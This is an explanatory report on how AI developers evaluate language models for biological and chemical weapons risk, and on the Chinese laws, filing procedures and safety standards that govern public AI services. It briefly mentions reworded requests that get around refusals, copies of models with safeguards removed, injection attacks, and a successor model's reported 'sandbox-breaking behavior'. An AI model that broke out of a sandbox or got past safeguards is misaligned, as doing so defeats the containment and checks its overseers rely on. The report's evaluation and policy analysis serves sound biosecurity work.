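# Whether Chinese AI developers test for biological and chemical weapons risk, and what Chinese law requires

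## What a test for biological or chemical weapons risk measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn a great deal of biology and chemistry in training. Most of this knowledge is useful to students, doctors and laboratories, but some of it could also help a person make a biological or chemical weapon. Several American developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States now test models for that risk.

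Chinese companies build some of the strongest AI models in the world, many of them with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. Binding rules in China also require the provider of a public generative AI service to assess it and file it with the regulator before launch. Whether that assessment covers weapons depends partly on the law and partly on what each company chooses to do. Both are hard to discuss clearly because people use the word "test" for three quite different exercises.

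### Capability, safeguards and uplift

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it attempts a task. Many are question sets with an answer key. Others require the model to explain why an experiment failed, and some newer ones give it tools and a task to complete, so that it works as an agent. A harmless example of an agent evaluation is BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026). It contains 100 routine laboratory tasks in which the agent has to interpret raw experimental data.

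A safeguard test measures whether a model refuses or blocks harmful requests, including those reworded or disguised to get around its restrictions.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, compared with other sources such as the internet. An uplift trial measures this by comparing how two groups of people perform the same task, one with the model and one without it.

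Different tests of the same model can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government decides that nobody should get help baking a cheese soufflé. Testers send one company's model 500 soufflé requests, phrased in every way they can think of, and it refuses them all, so it passes the safeguard test. They then give a copy of the model without refusal training a pastry school's exam on why soufflés collapse, and it outscores the teachers. The original model therefore has the knowledge a baker would need but refuses to provide it. A rival company's model answers all 500 requests in detail, but none of its recipes produces a soufflé. It fails the safeguard test badly but poses no danger. Neither company's scores show whether a beginner would do better with the model than with a library cookbook, which testers can learn only by having beginners try to bake a soufflé.

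Refusals can affect a test of what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses a question also fails to answer it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran models alone on a virology design problem and scored each refusal as zero. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Readers can tell which only if the developer discloses what safeguards were on during the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) include this disclosure in the reporting standard they proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

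The phrase "red teaming" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean trying to get past a model's refusals or having specialists probe how much the model knows. Developers often mention red teaming in a model card, the document they publish with a model on its uses, limits and test results. Readers can learn very little from such a mention unless the developer specifies which of these its testers did.

### What benchmark scores can and cannot show

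In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of biological tests by eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It found that benchmarks, meaning question sets that a computer can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

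Anyone can give every model the same benchmark questions, so the scores can be compared across companies and over time. But once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Two of the three benchmarks that Ho and Berg encountered most often had largely saturated by the time they wrote: LAB-Bench, which covers general laboratory research, and WMDP, a set of textbook-style questions on hazardous knowledge. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, had not. In that test, models troubleshoot laboratory problems, often from images. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%.

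Even a score like that is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg treat poor results as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but good results as highly ambiguous, since a question set leaves out most of what makes laboratory work hard. As long as models scored below experts, a developer could therefore use benchmarks to help rule out a danger. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this no longer works now that models beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

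The remaining tests, mainly red teaming and in-house uplift trials, might fill the gap, but Ho and Berg could conclude little from them. Their best example comes from Anthropic, which had disclosed more than any other company in the review. In one trial on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the danger threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. The scale may have run past 100%, but Anthropic had published neither its range nor the grading rubric. Some of the information companies withhold is hazardous, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains everything left out, and they note that companies have an incentive to test lightly or report selectively.

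As of mid-2025, they found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such evaluations. Alibaba and DeepSeek may have run them without disclosing it.

### The trial with 153 novices

Question sets don't measure hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text. People who doubt that chatbots could help an amateur make a biological weapon usually cite this difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without an instructor in a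 fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a non-pathogenic virus in place of a dangerous one.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling.

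This result is only partly reassuring. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Success was rarer than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, and the trial included no experts.

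Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation but appear to have found the opposite. Their novices worked on screen on eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Experts had also taken four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. Since the models were similar, the most likely reason for the different results is that these novices worked on screen rather than in a lab.

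It is unclear how long the difficulty of lab work will hold people back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the participants' poor lab skills were not the whole explanation. They also found that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warning biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a defence at all.

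Nobody has repeated the trial for each new model, because it is slow and expensive. According to METR's account of running it, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory. METR suggests running trials about twice a year, with faster tests at each release. That schedule relies on the developer being able to tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do for a model whose weights others have already downloaded.

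### What a detailed public account looks like

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the longer kind of model card, for a model that it offers to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a useful standard for comparison because a reader can follow it from threshold to release decision.

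Anthropic sets two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon of a known type with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-class specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new types of these weapons.

For the known weapons, Anthropic used question sets and long planning tasks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with 0.221 for experts. Two other Claude models scored 0.55 and 0.59 on that test, and Anthropic does not treat such small differences as meaningful. Because refusals would have lowered the scores, Anthropic took several of its results from an earlier "helpful-only"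 copy of the model, with the safeguards removed. In a separate chapter on safeguard tests, the model handled single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

For new weapons, the decision relied on specialists, who worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could supply. The biologists' median rating was 2. There is less evidence on chemistry. Every automated test concerned biology, and of the three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic describes, two rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0.

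Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model should count as having CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, because it produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes errors that only an expert would catch. It therefore released the model in two versions, with classifiers that screen the public one in real time. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of the successor that Anthropic released in November blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, while organisations can apply for fuller access.

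Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold still takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the November model stays below CB-2, but he asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He could make these criticisms only because Anthropic had published the threshold and the results.

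### The nine developers

Nine Chinese companies matter most here:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and develops the Seed models behind it.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, the search engine company, makes Ernie.
- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 for its reasoning model R1.
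- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models and video generators.
- StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models.

The best Chinese models are only months behind the American frontier in general ability, though the gap in biology or chemistry could be wider or narrower. The models that Hong and colleagues gave their novices date from the summer of 2025. A Chinese model months behind today's frontier is probably well ahead of those, so the study's result offers little reassurance about it.

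## What Chinese law requires before an AI service goes public

Companies submit filings for public AI services to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator for generative AI, which reviews both the service and the company's safety assessment. The binding rules on filing do not explicitly require a test for biological or chemical weapons risk, but they leave the content of the assessment to documents of much lower legal rank and to officials who test the model themselves.

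### The ranks of Chinese rules

China has no general AI statute yet. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, is speeding up work on one. For now, companies follow narrower rules on particular uses of AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey for the law firm Han Kun, traces these from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots. Regulators issued them within the framework of three statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

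| Rank | Issued by | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Regulations on controlled chemicals | Binding |
| Departmental measures | Ministries and agencies | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding, but subordinate to the two ranks above |
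| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Standard for AI agents, now in drafting | Binding once in effect |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | Voluntary in law, but used in filing |
| Technical document | TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards | TC260-003 (2024), on the same subject | No legal force of its own, but used in filing |
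| Framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance |

The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017) divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must implement, and recommended ones, which the state only "encourages" them to adopt. The authorities are supposed to make a standard mandatory where it protects health, life and property, or national security. Those grounds are broad enough to cover weapons risk, so the authorities could write a mandatory standard on it.

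The most important standard for filing is *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and in effect since 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but meeting it is in practice a condition of launch. The Interim Measures require a "security assessment" but don't describe one. In February 2024, TC260 set one out in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, under which providers had to run the assessment and submit the report when they filed. The 2025 standard was developed from that document. According to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and under its scope clause regulators and outside testing bodies can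 use it as a reference.

A company could therefore depart from the 2025 standard without breaking the Standardization Law. But it would then have to convince officials who judge filings against the standard, and it can't launch until they accept its filing. The large developers are probably familiar with the requirements, since Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft them. Officials may not apply every clause strictly. The American research centre CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that they can enforce its more stringent parts because the industry is so competitive and updates its models so quickly.

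### What the Interim Measures require

The main binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government departments, led by the CAC, issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that offers its model only through a programming interface for other companies' software also counts as a provider.

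Article 4 bans content that other laws and administrative regulations prohibit, and gives examples:

- incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- threats to national security or harm to the nation's image
- separatism, terrorism and extremism
- ethnic hatred and discrimination
- violence and obscenity
- false and harmful information

Biological and chemical weapons are not on the list. A model that explained how to make one would probably still violate Article 4, which forbids endangering national security, promoting terrorism and endangering other people's physical well-being. The list also bars a chatbot from producing any information that another statute prohibits.

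However, Article 4 regulates only a model's output, so a company can comply by making its model refuse to produce prohibited content, even if the model is capable of producing it. The article therefore gives providers a reason to run safeguard tests but no reason to run capability evaluations.

Article 17 requires assessment and filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older Chinese internet regulation and refers to services that people could use to express or shape opinions or to organise. The Measures don't define it. In practice it covers nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an account of the filing system in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing between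 April and June 2024.

These duties therefore depend on a service's reach among the public. The Interim Measures set no threshold for a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, so a weak chatbot open to everyone has to go through filing, while a far stronger model used only within a company does not. The measures do call on regulators to develop rules by type and grade of service, which could later include such a threshold. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was considering reserving the fuller review for a smaller number of high-risk models because it was struggling to keep up with the filings.

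After launch, providers that discover illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. When they discover a user doing something illegal, they must warn, restrict or cut off that person, keep the records and report the activity. A provider that noticed a user seeking help with a weapon would therefore have to act, but the Measures don't require providers to test beforehand how much help the model could give.

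Article 21 refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law and several other statutes for penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Providers can also face police penalties or criminal prosecution where another law provides for them.

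Some enforcement has been rapid. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, another Han Kun analysis (解 and 赵, 2023), reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services at the end of July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, because they lacked the necessary licence. The licence came under earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for content that algorithms generate or alter. Merits & Tree report that in 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Those totals do not show whether any case involved weapons.

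### Research, foreign users and open weights

The Interim Measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model, study it and let its own staff use it without filing anything. The Measures do not cover any danger that arises before launch, such as an employee misusing the model or an outsider stealing it.

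A service offered only to people abroad appears to fall outside them as well, since Article 2 refers to the public in the mainland. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. Other laws may still apply. A company that serves foreign customers from computers in China, for example, operates a network there and has to follow the Cybersecurity Law. If a foreign service reaches users in China without meeting Chinese requirements, Article 20 directs the CAC to have it blocked or dealt with by other means.

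The Measures don't mention the case of a Chinese company that uploads a model's weights for anyone to download but runs no chatbot or programming interface of its own. The better reading is probably that the upload alone requires no filing, because Article 22 distinguishes generative AI technology, meaning the models themselves, from a service that uses the technology to generate content. On that reading, the company has published technology, and whoever runs the model for the public in China becomes the provider.

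Article 22 could be read more broadly, because it includes services provided through interfaces "and other means", and a regulator could try to fit a public download under those words. Running the model on the user's own machine would not help the company much, since Merits & Tree report that the CAC announced filings for seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones. In those cases, though, a company supplied the finished service. The deep synthesis rules might reach further. 解 and colleagues explain that those rules require even some companies that only provide technical support to a service to file their algorithms. It is also unclear whether releasing weights publicly counts as technical support.

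The question matters less for the best-known Chinese developers, because most of them also run public chatbots in China and must file those. But the review covers the service, which may include the company's filters for blocked words and topics. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of those filters and can also retrain the model, so even a demanding review of the chatbot would reveal little about what people could do with the downloaded version.

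### One filing from start to finish

The southern city of Guangzhou has published a guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, that describes the filing process in some detail. Suppose a company there has built its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public.

The company will usually make two filings. The older one, the algorithm filing, dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The company completes it on a CAC website, submitting a letter of commitment, a description of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment, and a text for publication that explains in general terms how the algorithm works and what it is for. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed regarded this filing as largely a formality.

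The filing that can hold up a launch is the second one, for the model. According to the Guangzhou guide, it proceeds as follows:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and obtains a filing form.
2. It assesses the model internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model's safety.
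4. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the province forwards the file to the CAC in Beijing.
5. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to start a new filing.

The file describes the service, its training data and its content moderation. It includes the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy and the rules for the people who label training data. The company must also hand over its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Officials can therefore see any test questions about pathogens or nerve agents.

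The company provides two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one without. The unmoderated account lets officials see how the model behaves without an outer filter to catch bad answers. But the model normally keeps the refusals it learned in training, unlike Anthropic's "helpful-only" copies, so this account is of little use for measuring capability.

Bit Wise found no official description of the tests, but everyone interviewed agreed that the top priority was "content security", meaning control of politically or socially unacceptable output. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC passes the testing to outside agencies, which they did not name. Officials may ask about biological or chemical weapons, since Article 4 would give them grounds to, but there is no public evidence either way.

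The interview sources also disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or merely forward documents. The guide assigns testing to the provincial office, at least in Guangdong, which includes Guangzhou. Procedures may differ elsewhere, and they may have changed since 2024.

Experts have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, who reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that regulators had made registration more like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The Guangzhou procedure looks much more like what Sheehan described, because officials get access to a model before the public does, can require changes and can keep it offline. If the government decided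 to require weapons tests, it could enforce them through the existing procedure.

If a company's app only calls a model that has already completed filing, the company goes through a lighter procedure called registration. The Guangzhou guide doesn't require a safety assessment report for registration, so any weapons testing would have to be part of the original developer's filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures also requires providers to update their filings, but the Measures don't specify how much a model must change before officials examine it again, and developers now release new versions every few months.

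### What the register shows

After approval, the CAC adds the service to a public list with its filing number. Bit Wise counted 190 models on the list in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, and 435 registered apps and functions that call a filed model. The CAC announced another 48 services for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 for March and April, according to a second Digital Policy Alert notice. That brings the total to 868 services by the end of April.

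The list contains only successful filings. A company that doesn't pass can keep adjusting its model and trying again, so there is no clear point at which a filing has failed, and the CAC doesn't publish how many companies are still trying. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing. Bit Wise points out that the rest had not necessarily been turned down, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public service.

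The register does not include the safety assessment, the test questions or the officials' findings. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires officials and outside testers involved in assessments and inspections to keep confidential any state and commercial secrets they learn. Nothing in the Measures stops a company from publishing its own assessment, or just the part on weapons if there is one. An entry in the register therefore shows that officials accepted a service, but not whether anyone tested it for weapons risk.

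### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law ranks two levels above the Interim Measures, and a revised version that took effect on 1 January 2026 mentions AI for the first time. Under Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Every clause in the article describes what the state does, so the article gives developers no instructions, though it could justify a future rule on testing. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, also concluded that the new provision added no legal requirements.

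Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products and services to fix "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" as soon as they discover them, and to inform users and the authorities. It is difficult to read this as a duty concerning weapons, because the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and reliable and protecting data, although knowledge of dangerous biology could count as a risk in the ordinary sense. The article also applies to risks that a provider has already found, and does not require providers to look for dangerous biological knowledge.

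The amendment did increase the fines. The maximum for an ordinary company that neglects its duties to protect its network rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) where the consequences are grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). The penalties for prohibited content matter more to a chatbot provider. Under Article 69, a company that fails to stop prohibited information from spreading can be fined up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) in the most severe cases, and the authorities can close its service or revoke its business licence. That article covers information that users publish, but the Interim Measures treat the provider as the producer of what its model generates, so it isn't clear how the two apply together when a chatbot generates the harmful text.

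Article 48 comes closest to addressing weapons. It forbids anyone to use networks to publish information about making or selling prohibited or controlled items, or to set up websites or chat groups for teaching criminal methods. If the conduct falls short of a crime, the police can fine an organisation between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan and penalise the people responsible. A website with instructions for making a chemical weapon would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a chatbot "publishes" an answer it gives to one person in private, and the text of the law doesn't address this.

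### The mandatory standard for AI agents

A mandatory standard could impose a duty to test more directly than any of these statutes. The Standardization Administration of China ordered one for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, in a notice dated 27 June 2026, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划…的通知* (2026). TC260 is responsible for the standard, and the drafters are the telecoms company China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national centre for responding to cyber incidents. They have 18 months, so it should be finished around the end of 2027.

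The notice contains a title and a timetable but no requirements, so it is unclear whether the standard will cover biological or chemical weapons. Related documents suggest other priorities. In May 2026 the CAC and two other departments issued a policy on agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The policy requires developers to be able to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour, and also covers poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws.

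Other work on agents has a similar focus. Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes proposals for eight new agent standards, which deal mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that a draft guide published in July sets requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. Testing whether an agent could help someone plan work with a dangerous pathogen would be a large departure from these subjects.

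Still, the drafters could include one. The current standard is only recommended, but companies would have to comply with a mandatory standard under both the Standardization Law and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law. But the title limits the standard to applications of agents, so a company that only published weights could argue, much as it could under the Interim Measures, that it had not put an agent into use.

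### Laws on the weapons themselves

China's laws against biological and chemical weapons are separate from its rules on chatbots and probably much older, and they carry far heavier penalties. They prohibit making, handling or using dangerous things, and none was written with language models in mind.

The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring, stockpiling, holding or using biological weapons. It also prohibits inciting, funding or assisting others to obtain them "in any manner". Most of its detailed duties fall on laboratories, hospitals, companies and researchers who work with pathogens, genetic material or biotechnology. For example, high-risk and medium-risk biotechnology research and development requires approval or filing. A company that trains a general-purpose language model does none of this laboratory work, and the law does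 not require it to test how much information about such work the model can provide.

The ban on assistance could in principle reach further. If a developer deliberately built a model to help a group make a biological weapon, it would be hard to argue that the ban didn't apply. But the Biosecurity Law doesn't settle whether it counts as assistance when a developer releases a general-purpose model without testing it and later learns that someone has misused it. A court would first have to decide whether a model's answer is an act of the company.

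Under the Criminal Law, releasing poisons or pathogens in a way that endangers the public is a crime (Articles 114 and 115), and so is illegally making, trading, transporting or storing them (Article 125). The maximum penalty is death. These provisions target the person who handles the substance. Three others deal with information and come closer to an AI company:

- Article 295 punishes teaching criminal methods, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It requires intent, so carelessness about what a model might explain would not normally be enough.
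- Article 287-1 punishes serious cases of the conduct that Article 48 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids, such as publishing information on how to make prohibited items.
- Article 286-1 applies to providers of network services that neglect their security duties and refuse to correct the problem after a regulator orders them to, if serious consequences follow, such as the mass spread of illegal information.

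The last of these looks the most relevant to a careless provider, but it covers only duties that come from statutes and State Council regulations. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank lower, so breaching them would not be enough unless the breach also violated a statute or State Council regulation. The provider would also have had a warning and a chance to comply.

Separate State Council regulations on controlled chemicals, first issued in 1995, help China carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The regulations sort chemicals into four classes, starting with those that can be used as weapons, followed by ingredients for making them. They control production, sale, use, import and export, and their duties fall on businesses that deal in the chemicals. In 2015, the Ministry of Public Security and five other departments issued rules that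 prohibit anyone from publishing online how to make dangerous items, including highly toxic chemicals. These rules give a chatbot provider good reason to block such answers, but they also don't require it to find out what its model could explain without the block.

There is no well-known case of Chinese authorities applying any of these weapons provisions to a model's developer, though there could be an unpublicised one, since Chinese courts don't publish every judgment. Courts have held people criminally responsible for what an AI service produces in at least one other field. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit because of the sexual conversations it generated, and they appealed. They had built the app on an existing language model. A weapons case against a model's original developer would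 raise harder questions about intent and causation, particularly if the developer had published the weights and someone else had removed the model's refusals.

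## What the safety standard tests, and where weapons questions could fall

Providers base the safety assessment in a filing on the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Neither CSET's English translation nor the official Chinese text, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), mentions biological or chemical weapons.

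A provider can still include weapons questions in its tests, since several of the standard's categories are broad enough to cover them, but it can apparently meet every requirement without them. A model that answers every weapons question will usually pass anyway, because the standard sets pass marks for the whole test and none for any single subject.

### From training data to updates

The first requirements concern training data. Before a provider collects data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open-source dataset, it has to check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal and unhealthy information, the provider may not collect from that source. It has to check again after collecting, and it may not train on the data if it exceeds the same limit. The standard defines illegal and unhealthy information mainly as content that carries any of 29 listed risks,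 from subversion to invasion of privacy.

A source with 4% illegal content passes that check, so the provider also has to filter all its training data, using keywords, human reviewers or classification models (programs that sort content into categories). In the assessment, people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% have to be clean. An automated check covers at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample has to be clean.

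These steps probably remove little of the knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Much of it comes from textbooks and journals that are legal to publish, and an archive of virology papers might contain nothing on the list of 29 risks. The companion standard on training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), uses the same 5% limit and list. It is stricter about fine-tuning data, the smaller sets used to adapt a trained model to particular fields, and requires providers to remove all known risky content from them. Neither standard mentions weapons, although TC260's voluntary framework advises developers to keep weapons-related data out of training.

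During training, the provider has to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. To improve safety, the standard suggests keeping a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to correct the model, and retesting the model after each update. It also suggests fine-tuning the model on examples that people have labelled for safety. TC260's 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required the labelling rules to cover all 31 risks on the full list. The 2025 standard only recommends this, and assessors can treat the item as optional.

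The standard next requires tests of what the model produces. The share of sampled answers free of all 31 risks, which the standard calls the qualified rate, must be at least 90%. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others. The qualified rate is measured on the model's raw output, before any outside filter changes or blocks it. This makes the test more informative about open weights than a test of the finished chatbot would be, though not about a model that someone has retrained.

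Once the service is running, the provider has to watch for malicious inputs, including injection attacks, which hide instructions in the text a model reads, and adversarial attacks, which are designed to make the model misbehave. It also has to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. The 2024 technical document set the limit at three attempts in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider choose and publish its own. A person who kept asking for help with a nerve agent could be suspended if the screening recognised the requests.

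After an "important" update or upgrade, the provider must do its own new assessment of the model. The standard does not define "important". An early version of the technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), would also have required providers to file again with the regulator. TC260 removed that requirement from the clause before publishing the final document.

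### The 31 risks

All of these steps use one list of risks, which the standard divides into five groups. The last two columns give the minimum number of test questions a provider needs for each risk.

| Group | Risks | What they cover | Output test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; other content banned by laws and administrative regulations | 50 | 20 |
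| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 20 | None |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | 20 | None |

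The first group repeats the list of banned content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost word for word. The drafters mostly turned existing legal prohibitions into test categories, so biological and chemical weapons, which are missing from the Article 4 list, are missing from the first group too.

Five entries could cover a request for help with such a weapon. The national security entry fits best. Article 3 of the Biosecurity Law describes biosecurity as an important part of national security, so a reviewer could easily count instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen as a threat to it. But the same entry also covers content that damages national interests or the country's image, and a provider could write all 50 questions about those subjects.

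The entries on terrorism and violence apply to content that promotes them. If someone asked for a poison to use in an attack and the model helped, a reviewer would probably count the answer under one of these entries. A purely technical answer to a question that doesn't mention an attack promotes neither, even if it would help someone plan one.

The category of "other content" prohibited by laws and administrative regulations is broader, but a reviewer has to identify another law that prohibits the content. Article 48 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers publishing instructions for making prohibited items, qualifies if a chatbot's private answer counts as publishing. The 2015 rules on dangerous items are more specific, but on a strict reading they don't qualify, because they are departmental rules rather than laws or administrative regulations.

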